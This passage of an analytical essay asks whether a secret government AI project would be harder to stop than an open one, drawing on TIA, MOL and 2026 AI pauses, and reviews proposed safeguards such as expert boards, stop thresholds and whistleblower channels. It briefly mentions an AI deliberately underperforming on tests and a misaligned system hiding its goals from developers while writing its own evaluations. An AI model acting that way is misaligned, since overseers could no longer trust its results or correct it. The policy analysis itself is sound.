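Five months later, Sniffen (2004) reported in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* that intelligence agencies had taken over some of the work. People who knew the contracts told him that the surviving projects included some of the 18 that looked for hidden links between people, organizations and events. These had been among the most controversial parts of TIA. Congressional officials would not tell him which projects had ended and which had moved.

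Sniffen also described a little-known office called the Advanced Research and Development Activity, or ARDA, which paid for research for all the intelligence agencies. It had eight technical staff, a secret budget and offices inside the NSA's headquarters. A year before the ban, it had awarded $64 million in contracts for a program similar to TIA, and Congress left that program alone. At least six of the companies and university researchers involved had also worked on TIA.

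This overlap makes it harder to tell what continued. A researcher funded by ARDA in 2004 might have been doing TIA's work under another name or the work ARDA had ordered in 2002.

In February 2006 the magazine *National Journal* reported firmer evidence from documents and intelligence sources. According to the National Research Council's summary, much of TIA's research had moved to a group that built technology mainly for the NSA, a description that fits ARDA. Officials had renamed the main projects, apparently to hide what they were, and the funding continued, often under the same contracts.

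### What Congress had agreed to

Some critics thought Congress had only pretended to end TIA. Steven Aftergood told Sniffen that Congress's action looked like "a shell game", because nearly identical work could go on while officials said TIA was over.

But Congress disclosed that some work would continue. The exception was in the public text of the law, so any member who read the bill closely knew that the ban was incomplete. So did any member who listened to Senator Daniel Inouye. According to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003), he said on 25 September that the negotiators had agreed to let the classified work go on. He called it very important to the fight against terrorism overseas and said it had safeguards for Americans' civil liberties.

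Most members of Congress probably did not know which projects would survive, or that they would get new names. The committees that wrote the annex may have known. If the annex listed the projects, the new names hid them from the public and most of Congress, but not from the committees. If it described only a type of software, the agencies could choose which parts of TIA to keep. The annex is still secret, and no public evidence shows that anyone deceived the committees. But in early 2004 Senator Ron Wyden, who had fought to restrict TIA and sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still trying to make the government report all its data-mining projects to Congress, which suggests that he did not have a full list.

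The ban also had real effects. The president of Cycorp, a Texas company that had worked for Poindexter's office, said the office's closure had left a seven-figure gap in his budget. DARPA lost funding for LifeLog, a proposed diary of everything a person said and did, and for a project to identify people by their walk.

When Congress ended DARPA's funding for TIA, it also stopped research that the program's critics might have wanted to keep. PARC, a California laboratory, had been developing a device to stand between an analyst and a private database. The device would search the records to answer the analyst's question without identifying ordinary citizens. It would release names only to authorized users and keep a permanent log of the questions. Someone independent of the government would operate it.

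The National Research Council concluded that Congress had pushed the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and weakened the debate about its limits. Aftergood had made a similar point to CBS News, in *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*. He accepted that the technology might be useful against terrorists but thought the public needed some part in overseeing it. Their criticism is fair, but the ban at least limited where agencies could use the surviving tools. An outright transfer to the intelligence agencies might not have done so.

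### When the leader is misled

In both American cases, some people in charge knew that work would continue. Officials can also keep work going against the wishes of the person who ordered it to stop.

The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after it signed the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the program, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he tried to end his organization's weapons work in 1990 by drafting an order for the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to sign. The signed order came back with an extra paragraph that required the organization to keep its facilities ready for future production. Managers could therefore cite the order whether they wanted to stop the work or continue it.

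It is unclear from Alibek's account whether Gorbachev noticed the paragraph, and historians disagree about how much he knew of the program. He may have been deceived or may have accepted the compromise. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, issued another order to end the work. British and American experts then visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its main military laboratories, so they could not confirm that work there had stopped.

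### How an outsider could check

A public budget is the easiest evidence to find, but it can mislead. The cut in MOL's open budget request did not show that the camera work was continuing. A reviewer would also have needed to see the secret budget and check whether any part of it grew when the public request fell.

The end of a contract or the disappearance of a project name doesn't prove that the work stopped. The NRO ended its old contracts for the MOL camera and wrote new ones for the same tasks, so a reviewer who checked only whether Kodak's MOL contract had ended would have wrongly concluded that work on the camera had stopped. The agencies that took over TIA's projects reportedly kept many of the contracts but changed the project names, so a search for the old names would have missed the continuing work. It would be safer to compare descriptions of the work from before and after the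 supposed ending.

Large numbers of people are harder to hide, so the rapid departure of most of MOL's contractor staff is strong evidence that the government had stopped building a space station. It is much weaker evidence that work on the camera had stopped, because a small group of specialists can keep a research project going. A reviewer would need to know where those specialists went, not just how many people left.

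What happens to a cancelled program's buildings and equipment shows how easily officials could restart it. Stewart ordered the MOL launch site in California finished as cheaply as possible and then mothballed, which left the option of using it later. Kodak kept camera equipment in storage while NASA considered it. Giving the mirrors to an observatory was much better evidence that the program had ended, since the astronomers had to reshape them and the NRO could not easily have put them back into a satellite.

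Results help show whether a program has ended mainly when it was already producing them. The automatic satellite was not due to fly until 1973, so a lack of pictures in 1970 would not have shown whether the program had ended. An analyst who saw GAMBIT-3's newest pictures in 1975 might have concluded that DORIAN was still running, although the NRO had ended it years before.

A reviewer would therefore need several kinds of evidence, and enough access to follow people, money and equipment into other programs. Clearance for the supposedly ended program would not be enough. After June 1969, someone cleared only for DORIAN could have inspected all its remaining files and honestly reported that it was closing down. To find the camera, they would have needed clearance for the new numbered study, and in the field only the office running that study could grant it.

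## Whether a secret government AI project would be easier or harder to stop

As of December 2026, private companies still own the most advanced American AI systems, and no public evidence shows that the government is secretly building better ones. But the government has begun, partly in secret, to tell these companies to stop some of their work.

President Trump said in June that the government might take shares in the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). This would fall well short of nationalization, because a minority shareholder can't normally end a company's work or classify it. Ackerman (2026) went further and called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich owners should not control. Adam Thierer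 opposed government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always for the same reasons, such as safety and jobs.

Ownership and secrecy are separate. A government could own an AI company and publish its test results, or it could classify the work of a company that stays in private hands. The events of 2026 were closer to the second case.

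### What the government stopped in 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department used a rule that lets it confidentially tell a company that an export needs a license. The letter barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

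Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. In late June, officials let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Anthropic also promised to let the government test its future models before release. The Commerce Secretary warned in a letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" (Noqta, 2026).

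The order shows that the executive branch can take an AI model away from its users almost immediately, without asking Congress. It is weaker evidence that the government can end a project, because Anthropic kept both models and the order restricted who could use them, not whether the company could keep developing AI. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard essay points out that someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights, the numbers that make it up, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic exported anything. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent standard for using it.

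The letter was secret, but customers lost access, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and a company challenged the order in court on 23 June. It isn't clear how much this publicity contributed to the reversal, since officials were also negotiating with Anthropic. But a secret government project would have no customers to notice that anything had happened.

The rules for testing new models are less public. The government finished a voluntary testing framework around the start of August and had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. The government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all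 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models and notes that the public doesn't know which models it covers or who has access to the text. Officials have apparently used their influence more often than the public realized. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which it doesn't name, and describes this as something like a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped the right models, or how many they let through.

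The best-hidden stop was in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the NSA that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on problems whose solutions could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause this work. The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. Reuters then reported that Google had paused too (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

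This time a request was apparently enough, whereas in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The companies may have agreed with the NSA about the danger, or they may have learned from the June order what could follow a refusal. Secrecy probably also made the pause easier. According to Reuters' sources, the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers, but they could hardly campaign against it when the public had not heard of it. HEXAGON's supporters were in a similar position in April 1969.

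The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and demand to see any important code-breaking results first. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. If the NSA adopts these rules, one branch of AI research will look much like a small secret program, with private employees doing the work and the government deciding who may see it.

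Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. VandeHei thought the approach was smart, but Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters it would fail because foreign companies would do the same research freely.

In all of these cases, officials were stopping someone else's work. When an official blocks a company's model, the company loses money and the official loses little. In a government project, officials would be judging work they had approved and perhaps hidden. They would have less reason to look for problems and more reason to explain them away, as the Navy did with the A-12 Avenger.

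### The president as the only brake

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would leave the most important decisions to far too few people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide it because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was safe. An equally small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

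Kokotajlo thinks the project's leaders would tell the president early. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would lack the expertise to judge the safety evidence and would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo adds that probably no other part of the government could close the project without the president's approval.

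The history supports most of this. In 1945 Byrnes suggested that outside scientists review the atomic bomb project, but few qualified physicists were still outside it. The president also needs accurate information from subordinates, and officials had kept the worst estimates for the A-12 Avenger from being presented forcefully to Cheney.

Kokotajlo's last point is a little too strong. Leon Panetta ended a secret CIA program on the day he learned of it, and Mike McConnell apparently ended the stealth satellite a few months after he took office. Neither seems to have needed the president to act first. Congress can also refuse funding. But the president could have overruled both men, and the Senate twice failed to end the same satellite even though its intelligence committee unanimously supported ending it. A determined president could probably keep an AI project going against the wishes of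 everyone else who knew about it, at least until it needed a large new appropriation.

The MOL decision is a more hopeful precedent, because the Bureau of the Budget gave Nixon well-informed advice from outside the program. A president could get similar advice about an AI project, but only if some office outside the project employed people who understood it. The government may not have many such people. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, and the NSA might well be one of the project's main users.

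Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, agrees that the president would be in charge and sees this as an advantage. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted in 2024 that the government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks the project will produce the most powerful weapon in the world, and he would much rather have an elected government control it than the head of a company. He argues that courts, laws and military traditions have restrained governments for centuries, while the special arrangements AI companies made to restrain themselves failed their first test.

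His argument also applies to stopping a project. Competing companies may all keep going because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. A government that controlled the whole effort could decide to use up some of its lead over other countries and spend the time on safety.

This is a real advantage, and the 2026 cryptography pause is a small example of it. Officials could ask three rivals to stop at about the same time, so each company had less reason to worry about losing ground to the others. But having the authority to stop a project doesn't give officials a reason to use it. Cheney had full authority over the A-12 Avenger the whole time he was telling Congress it was fine. The checks Aschenbrenner relies on also work largely in public, because a court needs someone to bring a case and voters can't punish a decision they haven't heard about.

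Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem. He does not want Congress kept uninformed, as it was during the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, and that hardly anyone has worked out what its checks and balances should be.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are closer than they first appear. Both want to protect the model weights from theft, and both expect the White House to be involved. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the best systems can do and scientists to be able to criticize the safety evidence, while Aschenbrenner gives more weight to security and unified command. His arrangement helps more if the main danger is that rival companies can't slow down together, but outside critics help more if it is that the people in charge will misjudge or ignore the evidence,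 which was mostly the problem in past secret programs.

### One project and the race with China

Aschenbrenner's own example shows how hard it might be to use the authority he wants to create. He imagines officials who are no longer sure their AI is safe and are considering a three-month delay before training the next version. Then they learn that China has stolen the current version and is racing ahead.

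*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines the same difficulty. If Western developers pooled their computers, they might move faster and build a bigger lead over China, which would give them more time to pause later. But a government would probably justify the merger by the need to beat China, which would make it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. The merger could also prompt China to speed up, or the added bureaucracy could slow the United States down.

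Merging the companies would also remove rivals who know enough to expose each other's mistakes and have a reason to do it. The government could write strict rules for the single project to compensate, but it could also drop them without the project losing customers to a competitor. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It calls the question very uncertain and says nobody should be confident that a merger would be good.

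The argument about justification fits the Manhattan Project, which continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb. By then they had other uses for one. The argument fits MOL less well, which lost its only accepted mission to cheaper satellites and was never given another. An AI project would probably be more like the Manhattan Project in this respect. If the race with China were less close than officials had thought, they could still justify the project by its uses in medicine, weapons design or defense against hackers.

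The cryptography pause is some evidence against the idea that a race makes slowing down impossible. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The government asked for it anyway. But according to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results, and a pause that keeps discoveries from a rival is much easier to defend in a race than one that gives the rival time to catch up.

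Forethought was writing about a single project, which need not be secret. An openly merged project would gain the usual defenders of a large public program, but a secret one would have fewer of them. The merger would already reduce the number of outside experts, and secrecy would remove most of the rest.

### Whether the government could hide it

Some people doubt that a project this large could stay secret. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centers, a lot of electricity and vast numbers of specialized chips. Aschenbrenner's version would need a trillion-dollar computing cluster and new laws to fund it. Many of the researchers are also well known, and their colleagues would notice if a few hundred of them left to work in a secure building.

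Kokotajlo accepts that some ways of training an AI would be hard to conceal, for example if it had to learn continuously from millions of customers. But he expects that developers could keep AGI secret if they built it within the next few years. He guesses that companies already wait about three to nine months before announcing an important new ability.

A government would not have to hide the project's buildings, though the doubters are probably right that it couldn't. MOL was public, and hiding its camera was enough to keep most of its public critics arguing about the cover story. A government could likewise announce a national data center for scientific research and hide what it was training there, how capable the result was and whether it had failed its safety tests. Outsiders would need to know these things, far more than where the building is, to argue for stopping the project.

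The project's findings would also not have to stay secret for very long. The companies and the government kept the cryptography discoveries quiet from the summer until about the end of November, even though three competing firms were involved. The news then came out within days. If AI progress is fast enough, a few months of secrecy could cover the period in which a decision to stop would matter most.

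Contractors' accounts might still give something away, as Northrop's did in 2024, but probably only after officials had already decided what to do.

### An illustrative calculation

Secrecy excludes both people who might stop a project and people who might defend it, so whether it makes the project easier or harder to stop depends on whose absence matters more. A simple example with invented numbers can show what determines this.

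Suppose there are three independent ways to stop an open AI project, such as through the president, Congress and the courts, and each has a 20 percent chance of producing a serious attempt in any year. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 49 percent. If the project's defenders defeat a share *b* of these attempts, the yearly chance that the project stops is 0.49 × (1 − *b*).

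Only the president can stop a secret project, and the chance of an attempt is again 20 percent. The project has no defenders, so every attempt succeeds. Secrecy makes stopping easier if 0.49 × (1 − *b*) is less than 0.20, which is true when *b*, the share of attempts that the open project's defenders defeat, is more than about 0.59.

That figure is not absurd. DeLeon and other researchers found that governments struggle to end open programs, though nobody seems to have counted the failed attempts. But the figure changes a good deal with the assumptions.

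| What changes | Yearly chance of an attempt on the open project | Yearly chance that the secret project stops | Secrecy makes stopping easier if open defenders win more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 20% | 59% |
| The same events tend to set off all three open routes together | 35% | 20% | 43% |
| The president is readier to act because nobody will protest | 49% | 30% | 39% |
| The secret project has a 25% yearly chance of exposure, which opens all three routes but brings no defenders | 49% | 27% | 44% |
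| Officials filter bad news, so the president tries to stop the secret project half as often | 49% | 10% | 80% |
| Officials filter bad news, and cleared defenders also defeat half of the attempts | 49% | 5% | 90% |

The second row matters because the three routes are not fully independent. One frightening accident could lead the president, Congress and the courts to act in the same year, and then none of them might act for the next five. The third row is also plausible, since Nixon was willing to cancel HEXAGON partly because so few people would have noticed.

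The row about exposure probably overstates how much exposure would help to stop a secret project. Exposure helped to end the NSA's phone records program, but after Timber Wind became public, the Senate proposed more money for it. An exposed AI project might also gain supporters quickly, especially if the first thing the public learned was that the project was ahead of China.

The last two rows fit the evidence best. Some secret programs had powerful defenders, as HEXAGON did, and in several cases bad news reached the top slowly or in a milder form. If a secret AI project had the same problems, secrecy would make it easier to stop only if an open project's defenders would win at least eight or nine times out of ten. So secrecy is more likely to make an AI project harder to stop, unless the president already wants to stop it, in which case secrecy could make stopping it very easy.

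The example treats all the attempts in a year as one contest. If the defenders had to defeat each attempt separately, they would need to win about 64 percent of the time. The example also treats every stop as equal. Nixon's first decision, to cancel HEXAGON, would have counted as a success, but it would have been a mistake.

The length of the important period could matter more than any of this. If it lasted only six months and the yearly chances stayed the same, the chance of an attempt to stop the open project would be 28 percent, compared with 11 percent for the secret one. The break-even share would barely change, to about 63 percent, but both projects would probably finish before anyone tried to stop them.

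### How AI differs from the historical cases

Nixon could cancel MOL fairly easily because GAMBIT-3 was already taking good pictures. Most customers also had a substitute during the June order against Anthropic, since they could use another company's models for two weeks. If a single government project absorbed all the leading companies, there would be no such substitute. Officials would then see stopping the project as giving up the best AI in the country, and it would be more like HEXAGON, whose only substitute was poor and running out.

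However, a government that stops training a new AI model still has its old ones, whereas cancelling MOL left the Air Force with nothing from the program that it could use. Officials could then ask about the new model what Mayo asked about the camera, whether the improvement would change any decision. Keeping the old models is an important difference, and it should make pausing training easier than cancelling an AI project entirely, and easier than cancelling a satellite before its first flight.

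But the old models would also give people a reason to defend the project. MOL had never flown, so nobody depended on its pictures. The A-12 spy plane gained important supporters only after it began flying over North Vietnam. An AI project would produce something useful almost from the start. Kokotajlo imagines the military asking the AI for help with the next war, lawyers using it in lawsuits and security staff using it to find leakers. Everyone with access would ask it for advice, including about politics. The people who could stop the project might therefore be among the users who depend on it most, which was never true of a spy satellite that sent back film a few times a year.

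Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive in a war, whereas few people in 1969 thought that MOL would decide the Cold War. An official who agrees with him will see any stop as a possible defeat and will give little thought to cost. Budget officials, who did so much to end MOL and the A-12 spy plane, would therefore be much weaker opponents of an AI project. Cost might still matter if the project needed trillions of dollars, but mainly because it would have to go back to Congress for the money.

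The belief that AI would be decisive could also be wrong, as MOL's supporters may have been wrong about the value of sharper pictures. It is harder to test from inside a secret project, since most of the people cleared to study it would have joined because they already believed it.

An AI project would also be harder to end permanently. The government could close MOL's factories and give away its mirrors, but a model's weights are a computer file. Someone could copy them before a shutdown and run the model later, with far fewer computers than it took to train. A reviewer would have to check whether training had stopped, whether anyone was still using the model, and how many copies existed, and there may be no reliable way to count the copies. If a foreign government had stolen one, an American decision to stop would not affect that copy.

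Anyone who learned a new training method in a cancelled AI project would still know it afterwards. Soghoian said of the cryptography restrictions that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The MOL engineers also left with knowledge, but they could not build a space station on their own.

AI may also do much of the project's work. MOL employed thousands of people, but a project in which AI did most of the research might need only a few hundred, or fewer. Fewer people would lose their jobs in a shutdown, so the project would have fewer defenders among its workers, but fewer people would be in a position to notice a problem, object to it or tell a reporter. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, after thousands of its employees protested. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer people than Maven did.

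The loss of objectors is probably the more important of the two effects. Workers on a secret program can't campaign for it anyway, so their main power is to refuse, resign or leak. Joseph Rotblat was able to leave Los Alamos, but Aschenbrenner expects AI researchers to be constantly monitored and to have less freedom to leave, which would weaken this power further.

Automation could also affect the evidence, because the AI under review might run many of the tests and write up the results. Kokotajlo worries most about a system whose goals differ from what its developers intended and that hides this from them. Reviewers of satellite and aircraft programs did not face this problem. The danger is hard to measure and may be small, but if it is real, outside checking would matter more.

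Finally, other countries could not see a secret stop. When the Pentagon cancelled MOL, it announced the decision publicly, and the Soviet Union could watch for launches from Vandenberg. If the United States secretly paused an AI project, China would not know and so would have no reason to pause in return. American officials could offer to tell China, but they would first have to admit that the project existed and then prove that they had stopped it. The United States would therefore lose time without getting China to pause too, which gives officials a strong reason to decide against a secret pause.

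Secrecy might slow the race if China did not know about the project, because China would then have less reason to speed up. Kokotajlo once worried that openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. The Soviet Union knew more about the Manhattan Project than most members of Congress did. If he is right, secrecy would hide the project mainly from Americans who might want to stop it.

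## Rules that would keep a secret AI project possible to stop

Several secret programs kept going because the people who knew enough to object had no power to stop them, or because bad news reached the people in charge too late. The proposed remedies mostly give a few more people access to the secrets, or give more power to people who already have access.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed AI safety experts and proposed a detailed plan with seven safeguards for a project in which the US government takes over AGI development. She takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea.

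### Reviewers from a rival agency

MOL's most effective critics were the CIA and the Bureau of the Budget, which knew its secrets and had their own reasons to object. A rule could create similar critics of a secret AI project by requiring security clearances for a team from an agency that competes with the project for money or influence. The team would see the raw test results, and the president would have to hear from it before each major decision. This would help if nearly all the other cleared experts worked for the project.

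The added security risk is small, since perhaps a few dozen more people would know about the project, and most of them already handle secrets. Finding the right agency is harder, especially if the NSA is one of the project's users. One possibility is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models. Hastings-Woodhouse lists it as a source of experts, along with independent groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI.

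Managers could evade the rule by putting the worst results in a compartment the reviewers can't access, or by giving the rival agency early use of the AI. A rival may also object for selfish reasons, but a president can correct for an obvious bias more easily than for evidence nobody presented.

### Reports to Congress

Current law requires agencies to notify Congress before most secret programs begin, but it requires less when they end. A stricter rule would require notice of every start, ending and important change, such as a much larger training run, a new military use or a move to another agency. That would make it harder to continue a project under a new name.

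Yearly reports would be too slow if the AI improved greatly between them. Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams report to the project's leaders every quarter or so, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. They would also report whenever "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the methods, grew by a set factor. For their own tests, OpenAI has set this factor at 2, Anthropic at 4 and Google DeepMind at 6. A project that multiplied its effective compute by 64 would have to report six times at OpenAI's factor but only twice at Google DeepMind's.

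For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, beginning in 1959, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Her list of recipients includes the project's leaders, its auditors and the team that estimates risk, but not Congress. Including the few congressional leaders who already learn about the most secret programs would add little security risk. But managers could still describe a large change as routine, so someone would have to check the reports. She proposes a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. She would also separate the people who estimate the danger from those who decide what to do about it.

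### Money released after a review

Congress could fund the project for a few months at a time and release the rest of the money only if the project passed an independent review. If it failed, Congress would have to vote to release the money anyway. This rule would have helped the Senate when it tried to cancel the stealth satellite.

The rule's biggest weakness is timing, because an AI project would buy most of its chips and buildings before anyone knew whether the next model was dangerous. By then, withholding money might affect only salaries and electricity. Officials could also find money elsewhere, as the Manhattan Project did at first. Rationing computing time would probably work better. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan does roughly this by requiring approval for each training run above a new size.

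### Stop conditions fixed in advance

People can more easily agree on what result would be unacceptable before anyone has got one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to write down which abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making and using a biological weapon, would halt work until someone had dealt with the danger. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping, so that leaders got a warning first.

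This barely weakens security, since the list itself could stay secret. But managers could choose easy tests or interpret the results generously. An AI may also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. And leaders can change the conditions. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. She thinks a single government project would escape this pressure because it would have no American competitors, but fear of China could create the same pressure.

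Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard a threshold can be to apply. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

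Both versions could be honest, but someone who read only the public one would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its speed than it was. A president who saw only a short summary of a secret project's results could make the same mistake.

### A board that has to approve each step

Most secret programs continue unless somebody acts to stop them. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead have a secret AI project stop at fixed points, such as before training begins and before staff start using a new model, unless a supermajority of an expert board agreed to continue. The technical team would first have to present evidence that going further was safe. If the board had five members and approval took four votes, any two members could stop the work.

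She partly models her board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts to it, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The safety board can only make recommendations, but Congress would give hers the power to forbid a training run.

Any worker could also halt a run immediately, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line. The worker would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could order a halt too, but only through someone on site, because the data center would have no connection to outside networks.

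The board would be small but would need deep access. A president could evade it by appointing friendly experts or leaving seats empty, and managers could split a large training run into smaller ones. Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety argument for AI much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses to be necessary. A government in a hurry would have a strong reason to weaken such a board or never create it.

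The board would also limit how much AI could speed up the project's own research. A separate division would track other countries' progress and prepare for crises such as the theft of the model weights. This division could make a stop easier to accept, because officials would already have a plan for what to do next.

### Insiders and whistleblower law

Engineers often learn of a problem first but have no safe way to report it to anyone above their managers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people review an employee's disagreement and try to resolve it. Ideally, they have technical knowledge and come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case.

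Such a channel adds almost no security risk because the information stays among cleared people. Managers could still choose a friendly panel or work out who had complained, which might not be hard in a project of a few hundred people.

The law gives limited protection to workers who report concerns about secret programs. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect a federal employee who gives classified information to a reporter, and it does not cover the CIA, the NSA or other intelligence agencies. Under separate laws, staff at those agencies can take a concern involving classified information to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. But a worker who loses a clearance usually loses the job too, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left decisions about clearances largely to the executive branch.

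Many of the researchers would probably work for contractors. A law that Congress passed as a trial in 2013 and made permanent in 2016 protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it does not cover work for the intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that a worker might not be able to prove a specific danger, because experts disagree so much about AI's dangers. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She also suggests that Congress name dissent channels in the law, because the government office that handles whistleblower cases considers it "untested" whether current protections cover them.

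Employees of private AI companies can speak more freely than people who do classified work. In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told a committee of the British House of Commons about the safety concerns that led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). If their work had been classified, they could have gone to prison for describing it in public.

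### Publishing the results but not the weights

Kokotajlo's proposal in his AI Futures Project essay would bring in far more critics than any of these rules. Each developer would publish how well its best internal systems perform and keep an up-to-date safety argument open to public comment. At least 10,000 outside researchers, closely monitored, could use every model the developer was using internally. Employees could publicly criticize the safety argument without asking permission. Only the weights and other material that would let someone copy the system would stay secret.

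He estimates that this would apply 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the safety argument. The same few leaders would decide, but they would hear from people who didn't work for them. This would also avoid MOL's problem, where critics argued about the cover story.

Kokotajlo concedes that hostile groups would learn some things sooner. He thinks officials exaggerate this harm, partly because a safety argument would not help China build AI faster. Access to the models is riskier, because some of those 10,000 researchers could be working for a foreign government and could use a model's answers to train another one. A rival can also learn from a published score which goals are within reach.

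A developer could technically comply with the rule by publishing old scores, or by calling its best model unfinished so that it didn't count as in use. Kokotajlo wrote his proposal mainly for companies, and a government that accepted all of it could not keep its project very secret.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies began testing a compromise in late 2026 by letting a few outsiders see secret material and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behavior, makes the main argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally, so testing only the finished model would miss them.

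On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report on it. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six people from METR moved in, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

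METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The assessors could still publish their main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list much of what was missing.

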